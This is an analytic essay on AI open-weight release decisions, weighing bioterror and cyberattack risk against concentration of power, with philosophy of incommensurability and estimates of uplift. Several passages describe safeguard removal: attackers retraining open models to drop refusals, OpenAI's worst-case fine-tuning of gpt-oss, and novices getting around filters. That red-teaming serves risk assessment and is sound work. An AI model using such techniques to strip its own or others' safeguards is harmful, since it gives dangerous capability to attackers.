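P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The letter x marks the action under consideration, and b marks the baseline of doing nothing. For the world government, the first term is a gain of 0.01V and the second is a loss of 0.05V. In a release decision, a plague that could kill everyone would lower P, while a permanent oligarchy under which life remained tolerable would lower K. A dystopia that destroyed nearly all value would belong in P, so including it in K as well would count it twice.

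The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed choosing whatever makes an existential catastrophe least likely, a rule of thumb that depends only on P. This rule favours the world government. It is sound if nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best, since milder losses of freedom would then make little difference in the long run. One argument for this view is that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. Forethought replies that a dictator who never died might discover it and not care, or might deliberately avoid discovering it. If that is right, who holds power could affect the value of the future for as long as civilisation lasts.

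The weight K deserves depends on how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century but that the future will probably be less than 10% as good as it could be. If those figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If the figures are instead 99% and 1%, the second gain is 9,801 times the first.

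These ratios vary too widely to be a good basis for weighing one release against another. They also compare the value of solving each problem completely, which no release could do, and MacAskill concedes that improving the quality of the future is probably harder than improving the chance of survival. A more basic problem, raised in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, is that a related model in the same series multiplies factors between zero and one. It therefore can't represent a future worse than nothing, even though 80,000 Hours thinks permanent totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. But on a scale with negative values, an attack that ended a civilisation heading for permanent mass torture would count as an improvement, and few people would accept that as a guide to policy.

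Human extinction may not destroy all of the future's value. MacAskill thinks another species might rebuild civilisation after humans died out, or aliens might eventually settle this part of space. If those civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. A permanent dictatorship that destroyed more than a quarter of the future's value would then be worse than extinction, leaving aside the harm to people alive today.

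Another measure of concentration is the number of people who share power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) counts them in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people is eight steps, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is about one. On this scale, the great danger is rule by one person or a handful, and extending a democratic alliance to the rest of the world adds little. The measure concerns the variety of moral views among those in charge. Billions of people outside the alliance could fairly object that their exclusion makes only a small difference under this measure.

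### Objections from justice and from people alive today

All three units add up outcomes and ignore how they came about. A contented population under a ruler it cannot remove might lose nothing in health or income, yet many people would say the ruler wrongs it. MacAskill's series leaves aside whether a great future must come about through a just process. An analyst could include the injustice by deducting something for the loss of self-government itself. If that deduction were 0.05 a year and the regime did no other harm, the dictatorship over 100 million people would do as much harm as the pandemic after 240 years. But the 0.05 would have to come from moral judgement, because it cannot be measured.

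Measuring harm in money also gives less weight to the deaths of poor people, and measuring it in years of life gives less weight to the deaths of old people. An analyst can correct for this by valuing every death equally or by giving extra weight to the worst off, but both corrections are also moral judgements.

A stronger objection is that murder violates a right, and a wider distribution of power elsewhere cannot compensate the victim. Some people conclude that the two harms cannot be compared. But nearly every release option, including withholding the model, exposes someone to some risk of a grave wrong, so a rule against imposing such a risk would forbid nearly all of them. Rights can still rule out particular acts, such as knowingly supplying a group that plans an attack, and the other options can be compared by their risks.

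Other critics object that a million years of hypothetical descendants should not outweigh the claims of people alive today. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people in the present are a separate consideration, which generally favours preventing catastrophes. Greaves notes that if morality is mainly about benefiting particular people, it is less clear how bad extinction would be, since people who are never born miss nothing. She adds that those who doubt that extinction would be bad would probably still regard a takeover by a technologically equipped totalitarian regime as a catastrophe.

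If only people now alive count, a dictatorship's duration matters only up to a point. If the 100 million people under the dictatorship have 40 years left on average, it can affect at most 4 billion person-years. It would have to take at least 30% of the value of each year to equal the pandemic's 30 million deaths. If the regime rules all eight billion people now alive, it can affect 320 billion person-years, and taking less than half of one percent of each year's value would equal those deaths. That worldwide regime would have to take half the value of every remaining year to equal a pandemic that killed half of humanity.

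## Whether the harms can be ranked without a common unit

People often rank things they cannot measure. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang observes that a lifetime's achievement clearly adds more to a person's life than a slice of apple pie, though no single unit measures both. The lack of a common unit makes the two incommensurable, but they are still comparable because one ranks above the other. Two things are incomparable only if no ranking of any kind holds between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some philosophers treat "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms.

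Some release decisions are easy. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would probably let a small group kill millions of people, while withholding them would leave customers with two suppliers instead of three. Withholding is clearly better, even without a common unit for the two harms. The decision is harder when both harms are grave. According to Boot (2017), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a greater contribution to the public good could justify a policy, but worried that there was no scale for comparing policies that serve different goods.

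### Adding one safeguard

Chang imagines a diner choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie. The diner tastes both and finds that neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally tasty, any improvement would have put the pie ahead, so they were not equal.

The small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002) named in *The Possibility of Parity*, applies to a developer who must either publish the weights of a flaw-finding model or keep the model internal. The small improvement to publishing is one more safeguard. Before the developer publishes the weights, the maintainers of a widely used program repair the flaws that the model has found in it.

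1. Publishing is neither better nor worse overall than keeping the model internal.
2. Publishing after the repairs is better than publishing without them.
3. Publishing after the repairs is still not better than keeping the model internal.
4. If publishing and keeping the model internal were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By steps 2 and 3, they are not equally good.
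5. Publishing is therefore not better than keeping the model internal, not worse and not equally good.

The second step holds as long as the repairs cause no delay. The first and third steps are judgements about the overall merits, and someone with firm views about either harm will reject one of them. The argument is for people who are torn and find that the repairs don't help them decide.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

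Joseph Raz called such a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability" and concluded that the options are incomparable. In *Incommensurability and agency* (1999), he argues that reasons alone cannot fully explain what people choose in such cases. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, explains Raz's view as saying that reasons rule out the inferior options and people choose among the rest by will. On this view, a developer facing such a choice makes no mistake by either publishing the model or withholding it.

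That advice is reasonable in Raz's own example, a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. It is less satisfactory when strangers bear the consequences, because they can fairly ask for a better reason than the developer's preference. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* (2024) suggests using a decision process to choose among options that the substantive criteria leave unranked. For AI, that raises the question of whose process would be legitimate.

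Chang thinks the options are comparable. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", in which two things differ in value but neither is better. Her argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor. If one small change cannot make a comparison impossible, Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

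The same reasoning applies to a dictatorship and a pandemic. A 50-year dictatorship over 100 million people is clearly worse than an attack that kills one person. If adding one more death never makes the two harms incomparable, the dictatorship is still comparable to a pandemic that kills 30 million. But the argument resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, where small steps lead to an absurd conclusion only because "heap" is vague. Chang denies that her cases depend on vagueness.

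She advises committing to one option, which she believes can create a new reason to stick to it. Elson doubts that an act of will can do this, but accepts that a promise can. A company could therefore publish a release policy and promise to follow it, so that outsiders could rely on it. However, a promise to publish dangerous weights would not make publishing them wise.

John Broome rejects both incomparability and parity. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he argues that "better" has borderline cases, just as "redder" does. Some colours are definitely redder than a given orange, some are definitely not, and for those in between, "redder" is too imprecise to settle the matter. Each acceptable way of making such a word precise is a "sharpening", and a comparison is definitely true only if it holds on every sharpening.

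On the previous section's figures, a pandemic that kills 30 million people is as bad as the 50-year dictatorship if each year under the dictatorship loses 24% of its value. Suppose someone thinks the loss is between 15% and 40%, and regards no figure in that range as more correct than another. A pandemic that kills fewer than about 19 million people is then definitely less bad than the dictatorship, and one that kills more than 50 million is definitely worse. Between those limits, neither harm is definitely worse. Saving one million of the 30 million lives would be an enormous improvement, but neither harm would be definitely worse until about 11 million more were saved, at which point the pandemic would be definitely less bad.

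Broome once relied on a principle to show that vagueness leaves no room for the stronger kinds of incommensurability. In simplified form, it says that if B is definitely not better than A, then A is definitely better unless A is also definitely not better than B. Rabinowicz disputes the principle in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), and Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson. Suppose a traveller prefers large countries to other countries but does not otherwise care about size. France is a borderline large country and Ireland is definitely not large. Ireland is then definitely not the better destination, but it doesn't follow that France definitely is.

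Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he now puts more weight on how well vagueness explains bad sequences of choices. His view also has a practical advantage for developers, because it treats some borderline choices as more acceptable than others, depending on how many sharpenings favour them. A safeguard can therefore strengthen the case for publishing even if it doesn't settle the matter.

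### Ignorance or a gap in value

Another explanation is that one option is better but the developer doesn't know which. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the view that all hard choices are hard for this reason is a minority position. The paper distinguishes between choices that are hard because information is missing and choices that are hard because of the values involved.

Chang replies that the diner has authority over what tastes better to them, so missing information cannot explain the choice between desserts. She extends the point to an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and is confident that neither has shown more talent. But she accepts that confidence is harder to reach when the stakes are high. Her reply is much weaker for release decisions, because nobody has that kind of authority over the effects of publishing a model and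 the stakes are far higher than in an academic appointment.

Some basic facts are in dispute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identified the effect of open weights on market concentration as a key evidence gap. It expected more competition among companies that build applications, but was less sure about those that develop the underlying models. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power but says open models only partly solve the problem, because training and running them still takes a great deal of computing. Someone who cannot rank publishing against withholding may just not know how much publishing would disperse power.

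One way to separate ignorance from a gap in value is to suppose the facts are known. Suppose publishing would add exactly one chance in 1,000 of the pandemic and remove exactly one chance in 1,000 of the dictatorship. Someone who puts the yearly loss under dictatorship between 15% and 40% still could not rank the options. That range might contain an undiscovered correct figure, but no test of the model would reveal it.

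Better facts can still settle a decision even if the values remain unsettled. If publishing reduced the chance of the dictatorship by only 1 in 10,000, withholding would be better at every figure in the range. Even at a 40% loss, publishing would prevent an expected loss equal to 200,000 years of life but cause an expected loss equal to 1.2 million years.

Some exchange rates are matters of fact. Commey uses one that compares the harm caused by an extra unit of attacker capability with the harm prevented by an equal unit of defender capability. Researchers could estimate this rate from attacks and repairs, but they could not use the same method to estimate how bad it is to live under a dictator.

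### Rules against trading one harm for the other

Some people object to weighing the harms against each other at all. Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, treats domination itself as a loss of freedom. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's example, a slave with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree. By this standard, a company that controls an indispensable model without effective checks dominates its users even if it treats them well.

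Pettit's republican theory treats freedom from domination as a goal for institutions to promote, so a large reduction in domination can justify a small increase elsewhere. The theory doesn't establish that no gain in welfare justifies domination. That stronger claim would be an example of what James Griffin called "trumping", where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. Pettit's theory also gives courts, audits and elections at least as much importance as access to a model, because a published copy doesn't give citizens the right to challenge a decision or remove the person who made it.

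Some papers come close to an absolute rule against releasing models with severe misuse risks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours open release where it is safe, but says that a model nobody can release safely "must not be released at all". Such a rule would rest on the moral claim that no one may impose a risk of mass death on others, whatever the benefits. By contrast, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) weighs the benefits of openness, including wider participation in developing and governing AI, against the added risks.

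Tiny probabilities create problems for both absolute rules. If avoiding domination trumps welfare, a developer must publish a model when doing so would lower the chance of a dictatorship by one in a billion, even if it would also raise the chance of a pandemic by one in ten. If nobody may impose any risk of mass death, the developer must withhold a model when publishing it would add one chance in a billion of a pandemic, even if it would also remove one chance in ten of a permanent dictatorship. Few people would accept either result. Someone who held both rules would have no permissible option in either case, because publishing breaks one rule and withholding breaks the other.

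The usual fix is to set a threshold, such as a ban on any release that adds more than one chance in 10,000 of mass death. But 20 releases that each add 0.9 chances in 10,000 would all pass, even though together they add about 18, while a single release that adds 1.1 would fail. A limit on the total risk from all releases would avoid this, but developers would then have to divide the allowance among themselves.

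A threshold also needs a justification. Someone who prefers one in 10,000 to one in a million will probably say that the stricter limit would mean losing too much medicine, security or freedom. They are then weighing the risk of death against other goods, which the absolute rule was supposed to forbid. A threshold can still be useful, since a company under commercial pressure can adjust a fixed limit to suit itself less easily than it can a new calculation for each model.

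A defender of the rule about mass death could also distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. On this view, a developer who releases a model gives an attacker a weapon, while one who withholds it only fails to stop others from gaining power. The distinction is plausible for a small laboratory whose model would have been a useful alternative to a dominant firm's. It is much less plausible for the dominant firm, which increases its own power by withholding its model.

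Refusing to put a price on freedom need not mean that freedom always comes first. Raz considers a person offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. He thinks part of being a good companion is not treating companionship and money as exchangeable, but he denies that companionship is always worth more. Citizens could likewise refuse to sell their right to vote without believing that they must protect it no matter how many people would die.

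### Choosing with a partial ranking

A developer who cannot rank every option can still rank some of them. The table gives invented figures for five options, in chances per 100,000.

| Option | Mass-casualty attack | Entrenched dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use, weak security | 4 | 10 |
| Internal use, strong security | 2 | 9 |
| Selected users | 3 | 7 |
| Guarded public access | 5 | 6 |
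| Open weights | 12 | 5 |

Internal use with weak security carries a higher risk of both misuse and power concentration than internal use with strong security, so the developer can rule out the weak-security option without deciding how bad either harm is. The developer can't rule out any of the other four options this way, because each step towards wider access raises the risk of misuse and lowers the risk of power concentration.

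To go further, the developer needs at least a rough rate of exchange. Suppose the developer is sure only that the dictatorship would be between one and four times as bad as the attack. Throughout that range, release to selected users is better than internal use with strong security, and guarded public access is better than open weights. Guarded public access becomes better than release to selected users once the dictatorship is more than twice as bad as the attack. The developer has cut five options to two without an exact rate. Open weights would become the best option only if the dictatorship were more than seven times as bad.

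The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two standards for choosing among the remaining options. "Optimisation" requires an option at least as good as every other, which a partial ranking may not provide. "Maximisation", in the economist Amartya Sen's sense, requires only that no other option be better than the one chosen. Under Sen's standard, the developer may choose either selected users or guarded access.

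But a series of such choices can end badly. Suppose that in spring the maintainers of the widely used program offer to repair its flaws before the developer publishes the weights. The developer cannot rank publication after the repairs against internal use, and keeps the model internal. By autumn the maintainers have lost their funding and the offer has lapsed. The developer cannot rank publication without the repairs against internal use either, but this time it publishes. Neither choice looked wrong at the time, but the developer has published without the repairs when it could have published with them.

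Broome discusses the same puzzle using Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French Forces. If the options are incomparable or on a par, Broome finds it hard to show that either choice was wrong. If the difficulty is vagueness, he can show that one of them was. At any exact rate of exchange, if publishing after the repairs is better than internal use, the spring decision was a mistake. If it is not, internal use must be better than publishing without the repairs, so the autumn decision was a mistake. Which decision was wrong depends on the rate, so there may be no definite answer.

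A developer that has withheld a model may still publish it later if the facts change. If a rival published an equally capable model over the summer, publishing in the autumn would add less risk than before, and the developer would face a different choice. To avoid a series of choices that ends in something worse than an option it rejected earlier, a developer can record the options it turns down. Before choosing something worse than one of them, it should be able to name the new fact that justifies the change.

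### What an actual choice reveals

A developer that refuses to state an exchange rate between the two harms still implies a limit on that rate when it decides whether to publish. Suppose it believes that publishing would raise the probability of the attack by *a* and lower the probability of the dictatorship by *d*. If it decides on these two risks alone, it treats the dictatorship as at least *a*/*d* times as bad as the attack if it publishes, and at most *a*/*d* times as bad if it withholds.

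Several decisions can narrow the range. A company that publishes one model when *a*/*d* is 10 and withholds another when *a*/*d* is 40 acts as if the dictatorship were between 10 and 40 times as bad. If it withholds a third model when *a*/*d* is 5, no single rate fits all three decisions. The company may have changed its mind, applied different standards or cared about something else.

Companies nearly always care about more than these two harms. When Meta kept Muse Wonder closed and published Muse Spark Open three days later, it may have been protecting sales of its best model while attracting developers to the open one. Outsiders also rarely know what risks a company believed it was taking. If a company publishes a model because it thinks the model is harmless, outsiders learn almost nothing about how it would weigh a pandemic against a dictatorship.

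Even with accurate figures, the rate would describe only what the company had been willing to accept, largely on other people's behalf. A city that leaves a dangerous junction unrepaired to save $1 million shows that it is unwilling to pay that much to protect the people who use it, but its residents can still object that it should.

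## Estimating the misuse that a release would cause

Deciding how much weight to give each harm is of little use without an estimate of how much a release would add to each. Because there is no record of past AI-enabled disasters to count, analysts estimate catastrophic misuse through a chain of smaller questions, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

### The chain

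Let N be the number of people who would attempt an attack, and *a* the number of attempts each makes in a year. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and *u* the uplift, or the increase in that chance because the attacker has the model. D is the average number of deaths from a successful attack. If the release changes only the success rate, then

added expected deaths per year = N × *a* × *u* × D.

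Because *s* already includes the help attackers get from other models and tools, the formula measures marginal risk.

Suppose 10 people would each attempt an attack once every two years, and the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.15%. The release then adds 0.0025 successful attacks a year, or one every 400 years. Suppose also that 90% of successful attacks kill 10 people, 9% kill 10,000 and 1% kill 10 million. A successful attack then kills about 101,000 people on average, so the release adds about 250 expected deaths a year.

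A release may also lead more people to try. If the number who try doubles from 10 to 20, expected successes rise from 0.005 to 0.015 a year, and the release adds about 1,000 deaths a year, four times as many as if the number had stayed at 10.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a fuller version of this chain for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It compares the present with a future in which AI lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps people plan an attack.

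| Group | People | Share able to make the virus, before and after | Able people who would try each year, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3 per million, unchanged |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03 per million, 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01 per million, 0.02 per million |

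Righetti then allows for attackers who get caught, assumes that about one attack in five would start an epidemic, and estimates that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These totals are medians from simulations, so multiplying the central inputs doesn't reproduce them exactly. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a lower median of 8,000. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates 100,000 deaths a year.

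The extra 12,000 deaths are the effect of AI crossing both thresholds with no new safeguards. A single release would cause all of them only if it were the first to give attackers those abilities. The estimate also leaves out governments, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person.

### What forecasters expect

Other researchers have asked experts directly for the probability of an epidemic. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least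 1,200 expected deaths a year, and far more if a typical epidemic would kill well over 100,000 people.

Most participants thought AI would not reach that score until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

The survey also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models also had to have closed weights and resist attempts to get round their safeguards, and companies that make DNA had to screen customers and orders. This gives some support for withholding weights, but the reduction is the joint effect of several measures, and closing the weights would add little if screening achieved most of it.

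A follow-up survey tested some of the forecasters' assumptions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. In the trial, 6.6% finished with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI as well. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

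Forecasters had thus underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Even so, the trial only slightly changed their estimates of the danger. Among the 65 who answered again, the median risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their answer. They said a future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25% would move their estimate to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles. These forecasts include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so they overstate the baseline for deliberate misuse.

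### Trials with novices

The trial they were predicting is the best evidence on uplift in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet only or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

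Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, AI could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. The AI group did get further through most of the procedures. A pooled analysis added afterwards estimates that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

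Results on computer-based tasks look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and design tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. About 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

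The estimate depends heavily on which of these two results is used. In the earlier example, where the success rate without the model was 0.1%, multiplying that rate by 1.4 adds about 200 deaths a year, while multiplying it by 4.16 adds about 1,600. The laboratory figure is the better guide for an attacker who has to do the physical work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work, and that test scores do not show that anyone can carry out a whole experiment.

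But the laboratory result may understate what attackers could achieve. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. In the computer-based study, models working alone often beat the novices using them. People may therefore get more help from the same models once they learn to use them well. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, adds that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. The models in both studies are also more than a year old.

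Small trials of planning have given mixed results. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 raised them 1.7-fold, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The company tightened Opus 4's safeguards partly because of such tests.

In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial that informed the release of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users scored zero. The K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one K3 user, who scored 56, earned about 85% of that group's points.

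The trial cannot support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It had no group without AI, so it could not measure the uplift from either model. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the true share of Beam users who would make some progress could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. That person's score of 56 also matters more than the median of zero, because one capable attacker is enough to cause an epidemic.

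### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

All these trials measure what people do with an unmodified model. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so OpenAI tried to retrain gpt-oss as an attacker would before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first was whether retraining could bring the larger model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

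In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the open-weight model for answering harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology and web searching and another on 264 hacking challenges.

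OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The biology version scored lower than o3 on three of four internal tests and one point higher on the fourth. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most tests another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released. The hacking version barely improved, and it failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, and the company released it.

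This was a much stronger test than counting refusals, which any competent attacker can remove. However, OpenAI did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could already do and overstated the danger that gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might get more out of the model.

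The assumed attacker also differs from the novices in the trials. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should specify an attacker's skills, money and time before testing, because they often leave these assumptions unstated. For open weights, they need to describe more than one attacker, because a skilled person can retrain the model once and post the result for novices to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. The estimate therefore has to account for both the best retraining an expert could do and the number of novices who might use the resulting model.

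### The rise in cyberattacks in late 2026

Cyberattacks are common enough for authorities to track changes in them. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

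The change appears to have been sudden. Software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but on 22 September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported no comparable rise in attacks. As late as 3 November, officials said they had not seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the rise in discovered ones, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

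The British agency said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. In the chain, this raises the number of attempts per attacker, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Tests that measure only whether a model can complete a harder attack would miss this kind of harm.

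The figures do not show how much of the rise open models caused. Some attackers used resold access to closed models, and more might have done so without open models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had already described other causes in July, including underground markets for altered models and hackers' growing familiarity with AI. The Japanese figure counts reported breaches, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

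Investigators could learn more by recording which model attackers used in each incident and whether a substitute was available. Without those records, they can't trace the rise to any one release. The rise is also little guide to the risk in biology, where an attacker can't make thousands of cheap attempts from a computer, and it doesn't settle the dispute over whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

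### When small additions mislead

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models from other developers. Fifteen months later, Reflection compared Beam with 12, including gpt-oss-120b. Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model did not materially increase the threat relative to comparable open models.

Beam scored highest on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, with 61%, about twice the experts' reference score of 31%. But four other open models scored at least 60%, so Beam could add almost nothing by this measure even if it is far better than most experts at answering such questions.

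In the chain, the uplift from one release becomes part of *s* for the next, which is the accumulation that Bengio and colleagues warn about. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger in their own method and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of small steps made open models highly dangerous. Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison a "moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

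The problem can arise with just two releases. Suppose two companies each plan to publish an equally capable model on the same day, and either release, or both, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.5%. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing if the other goes ahead, even though the two together add 0.3 percentage points.

Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one company can prevent by acting alone, but a government that can set rules for both companies should consider their combined effect. Developers could report each model's risk against two baselines, the open models available today and those available on a fixed earlier date. The second comparison would show how much the total risk had changed since that date.

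### How long withholding helps

Withholding a model prevents misuse only until attackers can get an equally useful one elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. In biology, the hostile version of gpt-oss did about as well on outside tests as o3, which was only about four months older.

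If a model would add *h* expected deaths a year and an equal open model will arrive in *t* years, withholding it prevents about *h* × *t* deaths. Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year would come to 4,000 deaths over four months or 7,000 over seven months. These totals would apply only to the first model to cross the thresholds, and only if the hacking lag also held for biology.

The lag also depends on what developers decide. If the company considering a release is the leading developer of open models, an equally capable model may take much longer to arrive if that company waits, and longer still if several such companies wait. Publishing the weights can shorten the lag, because other developers can study them and build on them. Waiting can also prevent some harm permanently if defenders use the time to fix software flaws.

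Producing good evidence takes about as long as the lag itself. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. METR says that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and that developers launched four new leading models during the trial. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This schedule works for a hosted model, but a developer of open weights would have to wait for the result before publishing them, or accept that it might come too late.

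### The weakest inputs

More trials could narrow the estimate of uplift, but they don't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. Attempts are so rare that analysts have to infer that number from a few historical cases and from other kinds of violence. If there are ten times as many would-be attackers as assumed, the expected deaths from the release are also ten times higher.

It is also unclear whether people who gain the ability through AI would be more or less dangerous than those who already have it. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives people such skills also gives them a moral code. AI could give the skills to people without that training. Righetti instead assumes that an able biologist with a PhD is five times as likely to try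 as an able graduate, even after AI has made graduates more willing. If the graduates were as willing as the biologists, their expected attempts would be five times higher. Both views are plausible, and there are too few cases to choose between them.

Forecasters' disagreement reflects these gaps. Before they saw the trial's results, the middle half of their risk estimates in the follow-up survey ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold difference. A developer who treats the median of 0.3% as settled will be far too confident.

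The number of deaths is almost as uncertain. Both surveys asked about outbreaks that kill at least 100,000 people, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 and one that killed 100 million would count the same. But the largest epidemics can account for most of the expected deaths. In the first example, one in a hundred successful attacks caused 99% of them.

The average death toll from a successful attack can depend mainly on the worst case an analyst is willing to consider. Suppose every successful attack kills at least 100,000 people, and the chance of exceeding a given death toll halves each time the toll quadruples. Half of all successful attacks then kill fewer than 400,000. The average is 1.9 million deaths if no epidemic could kill more than 10 million people, and 19.9 million if the limit is a billion. Two developers could therefore agree on every other number in the chain and still differ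 tenfold about the harm from a release, because one thinks an engineered virus could kill at most 10 million people and the other thinks it could kill a billion.

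## Estimating how far withholding a model concentrates power

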